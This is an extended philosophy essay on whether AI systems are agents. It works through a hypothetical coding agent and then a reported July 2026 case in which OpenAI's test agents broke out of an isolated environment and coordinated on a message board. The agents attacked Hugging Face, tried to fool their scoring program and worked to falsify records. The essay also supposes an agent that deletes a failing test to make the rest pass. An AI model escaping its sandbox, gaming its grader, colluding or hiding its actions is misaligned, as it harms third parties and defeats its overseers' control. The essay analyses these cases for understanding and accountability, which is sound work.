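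Davidson's idea that one action can have several descriptions offers a simpler account. If David had run, he would also have been alarming the neighbours, just as the man who turned on his light was also alerting a prowler. The neighbours' prejudice would have made the second description true, but it wouldn't have made him run or made his running intentional. Their prejudice did limit his options, however, because he couldn't run to the car without looking like a thief to them, while a white colleague could.

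Krause has another reason for tying agency to other people's responses. She thinks that if we identify agency with what people intend and control, we will excuse them for harms they cause without meaning to. Her examples include Oedipus, who killed his father without knowing who he was, and a woman who unconsciously grips her handbag more tightly when a young Black man approaches. But a causal theorist can say that Oedipus killed his father, since he intentionally struck a man who was his father. The woman's grip may not have been intentional under any description, but we can ask her to notice and change the habit without deciding that it was an action.

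These cases support a weaker claim than Berdini's view that relations to others are part of agency itself. Ordering, prescribing and marrying are socially constituted, as are many other activities that matter to adults, such as voting and paying for things. Someone whom others prevent from doing any of these has lost a great deal. But to establish that agency itself is socially constituted, Berdini needs to show either that every exercise of agency is socially constituted, or that nobody could do anything on purpose without being able to do some of these activities.

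Berdini could argue that Celia's smaller acts are social as well, because Celia says "Turn off the machine" to give an order, an aim that makes sense only among people who give and take orders. This shows that some intentions are *about* other people, but not that they depend on how others respond, since Celia could intend to give an order to a man who has already gone home. And David's walk to the car didn't require any aim about other people's responses. He might have walked there just to get out of the cold. Berdini would have to explain how someone else's interpretation could help make that walk intentional when David already knew where he was going and why.

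## Which AI systems are agents if only their own organisation counts?

If facts about David alone make his walk to the car intentional, an individualist should also be able to tell whether an AI system is an agent by examining the system alone. Suppose a theatre's website has been charging some customers twice. The manager asks an AI coding agent to find and fix the fault without changing any customer records. It reads the code, runs tests, writes notes on the results and, after five hours, rewrites the payment code.

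The lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* call such a system a language agent. It is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text but has no memory between requests. Other software sends the model the task, its earlier notes and the latest results. That software then runs whatever command the model writes, records what happens and sends the model a new request. The model, its memory and its tools should therefore be assessed together, since the model alone couldn't repair anything.

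*Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper by Chai and Railton (2025, updated July 2026), counts coding agents among the most commercially mature AI agents. It reports that most modern agents already have components for reasoning, planning, memory, tool use and continual adaptation.

### Beliefs in a text file

On the causal theory, the theatre's agent acts intentionally if it has states that work as beliefs, desires and intentions, and these cause its behaviour in the right way. Suppose it writes in its notes, "The double charge happens when a customer clicks twice." It then simulates the two clicks, finds only one charge and deletes the line. The line worked much like a belief, because it guided the search and the agent dropped it when the evidence went against it. Similarly, "Next, check the payment server" might work as an intention.

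According to the slides, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents plausibly have beliefs and desires on most leading theories of mind. Some of these theories are realist, and treat beliefs as inner states that cause behaviour whether or not anyone finds it useful to mention them. Jerry Fodor, for example, thought that beliefs were sentences in an inner language, and a language agent has English sentences in its memory that affect what it does. For an interpretationist such as Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it is the best way to predict and understand it. If the manager assumes that the agent wants to fix the fault, she can predict that it will rerun its tests after changing the code. She could not feasibly predict this by calculating how all the numbers in the model will combine.

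The interpretationist answer may seem to count too many things as agents, since a marionette can also look as if it wants to cross the stage. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini exclude the marionette because the puppeteer's beliefs about each movement explain that movement. This reason does not exclude the theatre's agent, because nobody had beliefs about which line of code it would change.

Realists have a harder question to answer, because the agent's notes may not reveal why it acts. Suppose it deletes a failing test and writes that the test was out of date. It may really have deleted the test so that every remaining test would pass. Davidson distinguished having a reason from acting on it, and engineers can investigate that difference here by restarting the system from the same point with one line of its notes changed and seeing whether its next command changes too. Nobody can do this with Larry's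 trip to the barber. The experiment still would not show whether the model has learned to reason about what to do or only to imitate people who do.

The causes also have to work in the right way. If the agent meant to restart the payment server, but a typo in its command crashed the server, which then restarted automatically, the agent didn't restart it intentionally. A normal restart would pass something like Shepherd's test for control, because the agent could also have restarted a different server or waited until midnight.

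Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AI systems don't meet Davidson's conditions because their representations come from human developers rather than emerging from the systems themselves. He applied this to systems that learn as well as to those with hand-written rules. But no developer gave the theatre's agent its hypothesis about customers clicking twice. Although the words in its notes get their meaning from human speakers, the same is true of a child's first words.

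Patrick Butlin doubts that language agents have desires. In a 2024 paper that the slides summarise, he uses Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who has a mental state that makes him turn on radios, though he sees no value in doing so. Butlin thinks a real desire does more than make someone act. People acquire and revise their desires in ways that tend to make them fit together, whereas a language agent may simply receive its goal from a designer or, in the theatre's case, a manager.

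This matters more for whether the agent's life can go well or badly than for whether it acts. Butlin accepts that many language agents are agents. Davidson's notion of a pro attitude is also very undemanding, since even a yen to drink paint counts.

One might also doubt that the agent's states are stable enough to be beliefs and intentions. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that we shouldn't treat language-model agents as normal agents with coherent goals. Even with memory and tools, these systems inherit the problems of the models inside them, such as stating falsehoods, behaving unpredictably and breaking their rules when a user words a request cleverly.

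How strong this objection is depends on the system, so we need to check it again as models change. If a stray sentence on a web page could make the theatre's agent abandon the repair and write poems, it is hard to believe the agent ever intended to finish the repair. But if it keeps working on the fault for five hours despite dozens of failed tests, it seems to have a coherent goal, at least for that task. It might still be an unusual agent that fails in ways no human programmer would.

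### A rule it can break

A constitutive theorist asks whether the agent can govern itself by a norm. The manager told it not to change customer records. If the software blocks every command that would change them, the agent is being prevented from breaking her rule rather than following it.

Suppose instead that the agent can change the records, and that deleting some of them would be the quickest way to hide the fault. It might write that the manager's rule forbids this and look for another solution, or it might delete them anyway. Being able to break the rule doesn't show that the agent governs itself, since a kettle can also fail to boil water. To govern itself, the agent would have to use the rule as a standard for its own conduct. For example, if it found that one of its commands had altered three records, it might treat this as a mistake, restore them and tell the manager.

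For Korsgaard, the agent must also choose its principles. Chai and Railton point out that humans still set most of the goals of AI agents, and that the agents mainly choose sub-goals and plans. But a human programmer would also have got this job from the manager. She could judge the job by her other commitments and turn it down because of them, and that seems to be what matters. Training might give a model standards that lead it to refuse some tasks, but Korsgaard would still ask whether the system can reflect on those standards and revise them.

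Chai and Railton also think that AI agents lack a unified self, which seems to rule out self-government as Korsgaard understands it. But they compare AI agents to corporations, which can pursue goals and follow or violate norms without a unified psyche. Korsgaard herself explains a person's unity by comparing it to a city's constitution, so she should care most about whether the parts of the system work under the same principles. If the agent writes the manager's rule in its notes but the rule doesn't affect which commands it chooses, the agent isn't governing itself.

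Velleman's account fits language agents surprisingly well. He thinks that people tend to do what makes sense given what they think they are doing. A language model that has just written "I will now check the payment server" is likely to continue with a command that checks it, because its developers trained it to predict what comes next in a text. The agent's description of what it is doing may therefore help guide what it does. But it is doubtful that the agent aims to understand itself, since a text can be coherent without anyone trying to understand anything.

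### Staying in existence

Bacteria have minimal agency as Barandiaran and his colleagues define it, but the theatre's agent doesn't, because its norms don't come from a need to keep itself going. A bacterium that stops finding food will die. If the theatre's agent fails, customers go on paying twice, but the agent doesn't start to break down, and people maintain its computers whether or not it succeeds.

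Longin thinks that AI systems satisfy the conditions for minimal agency. He points out that we can distinguish them from their surroundings, that they use computing resources to interact with the world, and that they pursue programmed goals. But he also says that an agent must generate its own norms, and a goal that a programmer supplies doesn't seem to meet this condition.

An AI system could come closer to meeting this requirement by selling its services and using the money to rent its own computers. It would then depend on its own success to keep existing. But it is hard to see why it should need to do this to repair a website on purpose. A hunger striker acts on purpose while working against her own survival, so even a living agent's goals needn't help keep it alive.

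### Learning what leads to what

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, suggests a different way for a system to have goals of its own, and argues that only systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents. In supervised learning, developers give a system examples with the right answers, such as labelled photographs. In reinforcement learning, the system's outputs affect what happens next, and it learns to get as much reward as possible over a series of steps. Both kinds of system learn to respond selectively to their inputs, which is enough for agency on Fred Dretske's account, but only reinforcement learning is sensitive to the instrumental value of outputs.

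For example, suppose a quick patch to the website earns 2 points immediately and nothing later. Writing tests earns nothing at first but allows a proper repair worth 10 points. A system that learned only to get the largest immediate reward would choose the patch. Reinforcement learning favours writing the tests because doing so leads to a higher total reward.

Butlin (2024) proposes that something is an agent if its sensitivity to instrumental value can explain what it does. He thinks chatbots without further training are borderline cases and those tuned by reinforcement learning are agents, although the training he describes rewards single replies rather than whole conversations. The clearest cases are language agents that evaluate their own attempts and use the results to do better. The theatre's agent does this when it records why one repair failed and tries another. If its developers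 also rewarded the model for completing long tasks, that training would be another source of sensitivity to instrumental value.

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, makes the stronger claim that some systems can act for reasons. These systems use a model of their environment to predict the results of different actions, and they choose accordingly. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, replies that this isn't enough, because a reason must belong to the system as a whole. Your brain may calculate how to close your fingers around a cup, but you can't reflect on these calculations, and they don't seem to be your reasons for anything. The theatre's agent has an advantage here, because it can consult its notes at any later step and revise the reasons recorded there for what it is doing.

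### If its actions had different effects

Butlin looks at how a system learned to do what it does. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) instead define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if what it did had different effects. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do given the available information.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves in the direction it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

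> *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7

If it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. Suppose the ice gets worse and *p* falls to 0.25, so that the mouse usually slips. Its chance is then 0.3 if it chooses right and 0.7 if it chooses left. A mouse that has had time to learn this will start choosing left, so it is an agent. By contrast, a rock that happens to block a pipe would not change its shape if the pipe were wider.

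A thermostat is a harder case. Suppose it switches on a heater whenever the room falls below 20 degrees, and someone replaces the heater with a device that cools. At 18 degrees the thermostat switches the device on, the room gets colder and the device stays on. The thermostat hasn't adapted, so it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known that the device would cool the room, they would have made the thermostat switch it on when the room was too warm. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it *is* an agent. They say much the same about programs trained by reinforcement learning:

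| What we count as the system | If its actions had different effects | Agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat alone | It would follow the same rule and make a cold room colder | No |
| Thermostat and its design process | The designers would have given it a different rule | Yes |
| Trained program alone | It would usually keep the policy it learned | Generally no |
| Program and its training process | Retraining would produce a different policy | Yes |

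An individualist may suspect that the designers do all the adapting in the second row. They notice what the device does and change the rule, while the thermostat provides only a switch. Kenton and colleagues think it is an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This helps explain why the thermostat keeps a room warm so well. But it doesn't show that the thermostat has any agency of its own, and one that came together by chance would work just as well.

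The rival definition in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) does not depend on how a machine was created. A POMDP is a decision problem in which an agent must act without knowing the full state of the world. The approach is to look for a consistent interpretation of a machine's internal states as solving such a problem. This avoids crediting the thermostat with its designers' work, but even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation on which it influences the world. Its "actions" then exist only in the interpretation, which is a good reason not to rely on interpretation alone.

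Unlike the trained program on its own, the theatre's agent seems to adapt without anyone retraining it, even though the numbers in its model might also stay fixed throughout the task. Suppose the command for restarting the payment server now shuts it down permanently. If the agent reads this in the server's instructions, it can stop using the command and look for another way to restart the server. Kenton and colleagues point out that we can easily tell humans about such changes in ordinary language, and we can tell a language agent in the same way.

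Having a fixed policy isn't a reason to deny that the theatre's agent adapts, unless it is also a reason to deny that people do. If the agent's policy is a complete rule for responding to every possible set of notes and instructions, it was following the same rule before and after it read about the command. But we could also describe a person as following one enormous rule for responding to everything she might ever learn. Some newer systems also change during use. Chai and Railton describe recent advances in test-time training that let agents adapt their reasoning and decision-making during a task.

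### A profile for the theatre's agent

These tests disagree partly because they measure different things. Dung therefore describes a system's agency along five dimensions:

- **Goal-directedness** is at least the tendency to seek certain states in many situations and maintain them despite disturbances. At a higher level, the system represents how good various outcomes would be and which actions lead to them, and chooses on that basis.
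- **Autonomy** is the ability to start acting without someone else's prompting and, at a higher level, to rely more on learning than on built-in knowledge.
- **Efficacy** is the ability to affect the world directly, without someone else's mediation.
- **Planning** requires having learned that some things are worth doing for the sake of later results. A system that can plan further ahead scores higher.
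- **Intentionality** is the ability to act for reasons. Dung thinks it is enough to have beliefs and to be able to reflect on one's reasons and then endorse or revise them, but he leaves open whether there are other ways.

Psychologists can test for the higher level of goal-directedness in rats. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then separately make it dislike that food. If the rat presses less when it next sees the lever, before pressing has brought it the food again, it was pressing for the sake of the food and not merely out of habit. We could test the theatre's agent in a similar way by telling it after two hours that the theatre will close the website tonight. If it stops looking for the fault, or asks whether to continue, the value of the repair was affecting what it did.

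Dung's own examples include a version of ChatGPT that only answered prompts, so his verdicts don't carry over to the theatre's agent. Applying his dimensions to it gives roughly this profile:

| Dimension | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | High, if it passes the website test | It keeps looking for the fault when its first ideas fail |
| Autonomy | Medium | It needs a request to start, but then works for hours and learns from the results |
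| Efficacy | Low to medium | It changes a live website by itself, but doesn't act on physical objects |
| Planning | Fairly high | It does many things in the first hour only because they will help later |
| Intentionality | Uncertain | Its notes work like beliefs, but its stated reasons may not be what moves it |

The rating for efficacy is debatable. Dung gives the highest level only to systems that act directly on the physical world, but refunding a thousand customers affects people's lives more than moving a chair does.

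Chai and Railton also prefer a profile to a single scale. They grant some agency even to a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room and turns itself on when the floor gets dusty. Unlike the theatre's agent, the vacuum cleaner starts work without a request, but it plans much less. So neither is simply more of an agent than the other.

The choice of dimensions also affects the result. Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, uses eight, including embodiment. He scores a video recommendation system high on goal-directedness but very low on embodiment, partly because it doesn't maintain the physical conditions for its own existence. For Crook, self-maintenance therefore only affects a system's profile, while Barandiaran and his colleagues require it for agency.

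Efficacy causes a particular problem for individualists. Suppose two copies of the theatre's agent have the same model, notes and goals, but one runs its own commands while the other must wait for the manager to approve each one. The first copy has more efficacy on Dung's definition because its decisions take effect on the website without anyone's approval. An individualist could define efficacy as what a system *would* be able to do if nobody had to approve its commands, and then both copies would have the same amount. But the manager deciding whether to leave the agent alone for five hours needs to know what it can actually do.

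## What changes if an AI system's agency depends on its relations and setting?

The two copies of the theatre's agent differ only in their powers. But some researchers think whether either copy is an agent depends on something outside it, such as how an observer describes it, what its designers wanted, or whether anyone holds it accountable.

If an AI system's agency depends on its relations and setting, strange results could follow. The manager and a programmer might disagree about whether the same copy is an agent, and both be correct. A change in the law might also make the copy an agent without any change to its code.

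### Choosing a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a reference frame. They modify the conditions that Barandiaran and his colleagues proposed and arrive at four properties. An agent must be distinct from its surroundings, be the source of its actions, have a goal, and adapt what it does to pursue that goal. They argue that each property requires us to make a choice that the system itself doesn't determine, and a reference frame is a set of these four choices.

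The boundary between a system and its surroundings can be drawn in different places. Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or as part of her surroundings, depending on what she is doing. Similarly, we can count the notes of the theatre's agent as part of it or not. The agent can follow a plan for five hours with its notes but forgets everything between requests without them. But the agent with its notes and the agent without them are two different systems, so the difference between them doesn't show that agency depends on the observer, just as a cup weighing more with coffee in it doesn't show that weight does. Abel and colleagues expect this reply, so they don't rely on boundaries alone.

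Kenton and colleagues use a causal model to find out whether a system is the source of its actions, and they accept that the result depends on which variables the model includes. Their mouse on the icy floor changed direction when the ice got worse. A model without a variable for the ice couldn't represent this change, and we might conclude from it that the mouse wasn't an agent. But the mouse would still have adapted, and the smaller model leaves out that fact, so the two models aren't equally good.

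Goals are harder, because any behaviour fits some goal. We could say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Researchers who try to infer a system's goals from its behaviour face a mathematical version of this problem. Suppose the system receives reward r₀ now, r₁ at the next step and so on, and that later rewards count for less by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Its total reward is:

> r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

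If every reward is zero, the total is zero whatever the system does, so any behaviour is optimal. The hypothesis that the system gets no reward for anything would therefore fit any behaviour, and so is no use for predicting what the system will do. By contrast, assuming that the theatre's agent wants to fix the fault does help the manager predict what it will do.

Abel and colleagues reply that preferring useful explanations is a further commitment. They are right, but people make the same commitment when they explain planets and diseases, so it gives no special reason to think goals are arbitrary.

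Whether a system adapts depends on what we count as adapting. A vending machine gives you tea if you press one button and soup if you press another. It adapts if any change in output counts, but not if adapting requires a change in the rule it follows. People who disagree about whether the machine adapts may agree about everything it does and be using the word in different senses.

Does all this make agency arbitrary, or only relative? Velocity is relative without being arbitrary. Suppose a woman walks at 1 metre per second towards the front of a train that is moving at 30 metres per second. She is moving at 1 metre per second relative to the train and at 31 relative to the platform. Neither figure is her real velocity, but each is the only correct answer in its frame, and a simple rule takes us from one to the other:

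> velocity relative to the platform = velocity relative to the train + 30

Some facts are also the same in both frames, such as whether she catches up with a friend further along the carriage.

Nobody has given a similar rule for agency. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame "arbitrary", but they also say that they have no rigorous definition of a frame and that it is unclear how we should choose one. Without a definition and a way to choose, the comparison with velocity is unsupported. Their argument does show that people who ask whether something is an agent should say what they are asking, but it doesn't show that all answers are equally good.

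The argument also doesn't show that agency is relational in Berdini's sense. Once we choose a frame, facts about the system alone may settle whether it is an agent in that frame. The argument applies to people as much as to machines, so it can't show that AI systems in particular are agents only because observers see them that way.

### Whose goals?

In "Human Goals Are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)" (2021), Elena Popa accepts that AI systems can identify and pursue goals. But she argues that they rely on human goals and values that people have built into them, and so depend on human agents. She concludes that we can't hold AI systems morally responsible and should look at how people design and use them.

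The theatre's agent does depend on human goals in some ways. It wouldn't be looking for the fault if the manager hadn't wanted a repair, and charging customers twice is a fault only because of what people want the website to do. But suppose the manager learns an hour later that the theatre is closing for good, stops caring about the website, and forgets to tell the agent. Nobody now has the goal of repairing it, yet the agent goes on running tests and revising its plan as before. If the manager's goal were part of the agent's agency, as a second player is part of a duet, the agent would have lost some of its agency when she changed her mind. Her goal seems instead to explain where the agent's goal came from.

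Popa could answer that she means the designers' more general goals, since they still want the product to do what customers ask. This avoids the problem of the forgetful manager. But an AI system can come to pursue something that none of its designers wanted. Their goals may then help explain how it came to behave as it does, but we can't tell from them what it is doing. Popa's conclusion about responsibility may still be right, because people can be responsible for what they have made even if it has goals of its own.

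In *Social Agency for Artifacts*, Symons and Abumusab (2024) connect agency to a system's setting without making agency depend on human goals. They think agency comes in different kinds and degrees, which both vary with context. A self-driving car might have a high level of agency on a motorway and less in a busy city. It might have almost no social agency, because it can't adjust to local customs. For example, pedestrians on a narrow street in Lisbon may expect a car to drive partly onto the pavement to let an ambulance pass, while pedestrians in San Francisco might find this alarming.

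One might object that the car doesn't lose anything at the city limits, because it could never cope with crowds and this just didn't matter on the motorway. It is more precise to say the car has a fixed set of abilities, some of them useful only in certain places. We could add these to the kind of profile Dung proposes, with separate entries for motorways and cities. An individualist can accept such a profile, because every entry describes what this car would do in given surroundings.

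Symons and Abumusab deny that a chatbot's status as an agent can depend on how people perceive it or on its relationship with them. They use "social agent" to mean something that acts *in* the social world. They argue that chatbots meet Barandiaran and his colleagues' conditions for agency at the level of conversation, because a chatbot is one of two distinguishable speakers, adjusts what it writes, and follows norms, such as the 23 rules that developers built into the chatbot Sparrow.

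The last of these claims is the weakest, because a minimal agent must have its own norms, and Sparrow's developers chose its rules. If following built-in rules were enough, a parking meter would also meet the condition.

### Agency as a licence

Timaite and Castelle take a more radical view in *Agents without Agency*. They argue that agency is determined through social interaction, rather than being a property of an AI system, and that it can vary with the observer or the legal setting. They recommend asking when people start to treat something as an agent, instead of what it contains. Grammar gives clues about this in some languages. Samoan, for example, has a special marker for whoever acts on something else, so anthropologists can study whom speakers present as agents.

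Timaite and Castelle distinguish two aspects of agency, flexibility and accountability, following the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman. Flexibility includes controlling and designing one's behaviour and anticipating how others will react. Accountability includes being open to praise and blame and having rights and duties. Timaite and Castelle examined six definitions of an agent that AI researchers published in the 1990s. All six included some form of flexibility, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included any form of accountability.

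They think something similar is wrong with recent talk of "increasingly agentic" AI, and they criticise Symons and Abumusab for still treating agency as something an individual system has. To test whether we regard an AI system as an agent, they suggest asking whether we would blame it, think it truly answerable for what it did, or give it a present and expect one in return. They expect these questions to sound absurd today, but think talk of AI agency would begin to make sense if people and courts came to hold such systems accountable consistently.

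Some kinds of agency do depend on relations and setting. California has both granted and withdrawn permission for driverless cars to operate on its roads, and a car's permission depends on the state, not on the car's software. But a car whose permission had just expired would still steer around a cyclist, so we need separate words for a car's abilities and its permissions. People can also hold something accountable when it has not acted, as when a village blames its river for floods.

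Their warning about "agency washing" also creates a difficulty for them. They fear that a company will persuade the public that its product is an agent so that people blame the product instead of the company. This sounds like a complaint about deception, but if agency is only a matter of whom people treat as an agent, a company that persuaded everyone would have made its claim true.

They could reply that the company does wrong by escaping blame it deserves, not by deceiving people, and that this is so whether or not its product is an agent. This is a good reply, but it requires a way to tell who deserves blame regardless of whom people actually blame. If we have a way to do that, we can also decide who is responsible without first deciding that no AI system is an agent.

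### When a group is an agent

Relations might matter in a different way when many AI systems work together. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be an agent in its own right if it has goals and representations of the world and can act on them. A company or a court may be an agent in this sense, unlike a queue at a bus stop.

Such a group needs a way to keep its judgements consistent, which is harder than it sounds. Suppose three people run the theatre. They will install a repair tonight only if the fault is serious (p) and the repair is safe (q):

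| | p: the fault is serious | q: the repair is safe | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Ben** | Yes | No | No |
| **Cleo** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's views are consistent. But if they vote on every question, the group accepts that the fault is serious and that the repair is safe but rejects the claim that both are true, so it has no coherent view to act on.

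List and Pettit proved in 2002 that changing the voting rule doesn't remove the problem. No procedure can always give a group complete and consistent judgements on p, q and "p and q" if it allows members to hold any consistent views, gives every member equal weight, and settles each question in the same way from the members' views on that question.

A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of these conditions. For example, Ann, Ben and Cleo could vote only on p and q and accept whatever follows. They would then install the repair, although two of the three think the requirements for installing it haven't been met. List and Pettit think this is why a group agent is more than a summary of its members. To know what the group thinks about "p and q", we need to know how the group is organised as well as what most of its members think.

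Pauer-Studer objects in "A Constitutive Account of Group Agency" (2014) that a functional account like this leaves out the group's commitment to norms. Suppose a computer program silently corrected the theatre's minutes to keep the recorded decisions consistent. The group might function well enough, but Ann, Ben and Cleo wouldn't be bound by a procedure they had accepted. If they had agreed to follow their votes on p and q, Ben could remind Cleo of the agreement when she complained about the result.

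List and Pettit can answer that the commitment affects whether a group is responsible, not whether it acts. The disagreement between causal and constitutive accounts then recurs at the level of groups. A group agent depends constitutively on relations among its own members. An individualist can therefore treat the group as the individual and still deny that it needs recognition from outsiders to be an agent.

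### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had given the agents cybersecurity problems in an isolated environment and turned off some safeguards to measure what they could do. The agents found ways to reach the internet and to leave one another messages, neither of which OpenAI had intended.

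METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the fullest outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its researchers wrote it with a colleague from Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Many of the agents had accidentally been given problems that were impossible to solve as instructed. They set out to fool the program that would score their work, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that program worked. They wrongly believed that it would check whether they had found their answers in the permitted way. It is hard to explain why they spent days trying to get round this check without mentioning that belief.

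METR describes the limits of this evidence. The researchers had six days at OpenAI and couldn't run the model behind most of the activity. They relied on another OpenAI model to read transcripts too long for people to read, even though that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that its summaries may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report.

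### Who acted?

An "agent" in these reports is a single run, in which a model works on one problem with its own notes and tools. But we could also say that the model acted, or the group, or the whole system, or OpenAI:

| Candidate | Reason to call it the agent | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **One run** | It pursued a task and decided whether to join the attack | No single run carried out the whole attack |
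| **The model** | About 95% of the agents were runs of the same model | It does nothing until someone runs it |
| **The group of runs** | It divided up work and got further than one run probably could | Its members came and went, and some worked at cross purposes |
| **The system with its tools** | The runs could have done nothing without computers and a way to communicate | Many of its parts had no goals |
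| **The company** | It set up the tests and could have stopped them | It didn't intend the attack |

The case for treating single runs as agents is strong. According to METR, runs recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, because they thought it would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. In comments under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a post about the report on the forum LessWrong, readers quote a run that concluded the activity was malicious and that it should stay out. Another run had helped with the attack but vetoed a plan to deceive people. If these records show why the runs acted as they did, each responded to considerations that others ignored or judged less important.

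Calling the model the agent makes these differences hard to describe. Runs of the same model asked one another for help, argued, and talked one another into taking risks, and it would be odd to say that the model persuaded itself. But the shared model helps explain why the runs behaved so similarly. Of 533 runs that were on the message board for at least four hours before the attack started, more than 90% soon joined it. Some of this similarity may come from training. An OpenAI researcher told METR that agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases, though METR did not investigate whether this explained the runs' behavior.

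The group may also have been an agent, since it had a shared aim and some organisation. One run sent hundreds of assignments to others, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. METR found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen runs had received work that traced back to it. The runs developed signals for claiming, pausing and vetoing jobs. Some accepted a high risk of failing their own tasks so that the others could learn something.

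This last fact bears on Pauer-Studer's complaint. Some runs pressured the others they recruited for these risky experiments, and one asked another to "please honor commit". So the group seemed to have something like a commitment to norms. This might only have been language the model had learned from people, but some runs did give up their own chances of success, as such a commitment would require.

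However, List and Pettit also require a group agent to be able to keep its judgements consistent, and a coordinator can hand out work without settling what the group believes. METR found duplicated effort and conflicts. The attack also faded once many runs had ended, including those of all the coordinators METR had identified, whereas a company can usually replace a manager who leaves. The group therefore seems to have been something between a crowd and a company, and it may have acted as one agent in some projects without being a lasting agent.

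We also have to say which group we mean. About 500 of the runs that used the message board never joined the attack, so the group that shared information wasn't the same as the group that broke in.

The larger system includes the runs, their tools and the message board. A run with no tools could only have written text, so we can't explain what the runs did without mentioning their tools. But that doesn't make the tools part of the agent, just as a burglar's gloves help him burgle a house without being part of the burglar. The message board was more like the group's notebook, because it preserved information that no single run could have kept. Still, the group seems to have used the board to pursue its aims, and nothing suggests that the board had aims of its own.

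OpenAI is the clearest example of a group agent here, since it has managers, policies and ways to settle disagreements. OpenAI ran the tests intentionally, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company didn't know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. So it didn't attack Hugging Face intentionally, although running the tests helped cause the attack.

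In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI says that the models' actions were "unintended" and a by-product of trying to solve the tests. The company didn't intend the actions, but the runs may still have acted intentionally, just as a delivery driver can intentionally take a short cut across a field without his employer having intended it.

These answers can be true together. A run may have acted as part of a group, using tools, while OpenAI carried out a test. We need to choose between them only if we think exactly one thing can be the agent.

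### Does the developer get off more lightly?

Companies might prefer that we call their products agents, because saying "the agents did it" can suggest that the people who built and tested them had no part in it. Timaite and Castelle worry that giving AI systems legal personhood would let companies avoid liability in this way. Ordinary judgements may also help a company or a user shift the blame. People who read Carro and Lagnado's stories blamed the user less when the AI system chose by itself to hack bank accounts.

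Refusing to talk about agency also carries a risk. If an investigator could say only that some software had malfunctioned, she would have trouble asking why the agent in one run refused to join when those in hundreds of others didn't. She might not ask whether the agents understood the limits of their task, tried to hide what they were doing, or would do it again. METR investigated the agents' reasoning, concealment attempts and collaboration, and found that they had worked on ways to falsify their own records. A search for a single faulty component could easily miss this, and anyone planning the next test needs to know it.

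We can avoid both risks, because deciding that a system is an agent doesn't by itself move responsibility from one place to another. To see this, compare two descriptions of what happened in July. On one, some programs malfunctioned. On the other, about 700 agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the following is true on either description:

- OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for the tests.
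- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about an earlier test. Staff found that agents were using an improvised message board, and the team on call advised that they didn't need to stop the test.
- After an outage in early July, the company made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, the day before the events that led to the attack.
- It noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended.

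OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signs could have led it to respond sooner. How much blame it deserves depends on facts like these, what it could have foreseen, and what precautions were reasonable. Calling the runs agents doesn't change any of these.

Someone might object that a later agent often relieves an earlier one of responsibility. If you leave a ladder in your garden and a burglar uses it to rob your neighbour, we mainly blame the burglar. Hart and Honoré thought we usually stop tracing harm back through its causes when we reach a free and deliberate act. If the runs acted deliberately, perhaps we should stop with them.

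But it matters that the burglar is independent of you and that other people can make him answer for what he did. An employer doesn't escape liability just because her employee decided how to do his job, and a man who gives matches to a small child isn't excused because the child lit the fire on purpose. OpenAI built the model, set the tasks and decided when to run it. The runs had no money to pay Hugging Face for the damage, and most of them had probably ended before anyone could question them. Showing that the runs were agents isn't enough to move responsibility to them, because one would also have to show that they were accountable and that their part reduced OpenAI's responsibility.

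One party's responsibility doesn't necessarily reduce another's. If two people plan a robbery together, each can be fully to blame for it. So even if an AI system someday became accountable for what it did, its developer might be no less responsible than before.

An AI system's actions can still be evidence about its developer. Symons and Abumusab argue that after a crash involving a self-driving car, we have to separate the car's decisions from the driver's to judge either the driver or the people who wrote the software. Anti-lock brakes, for example, adjust the pressure on each wheel faster than a person could notice, so we can't blame the driver for those adjustments. Describing what the car did by itself can therefore direct attention *towards* the developers. Symons and Abumusab think we can do this without supposing that the car deserves praise or blame.

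A detailed history of what the agents did also makes it harder for OpenAI to claim that the break-in was simply bad luck. OpenAI reports that agents were already leaving one another messages in May, and that an earlier message board was available while it trained the research agents that set up the July board. If agents had first used a message board in July, the company could more easily say that nobody could have expected what happened.

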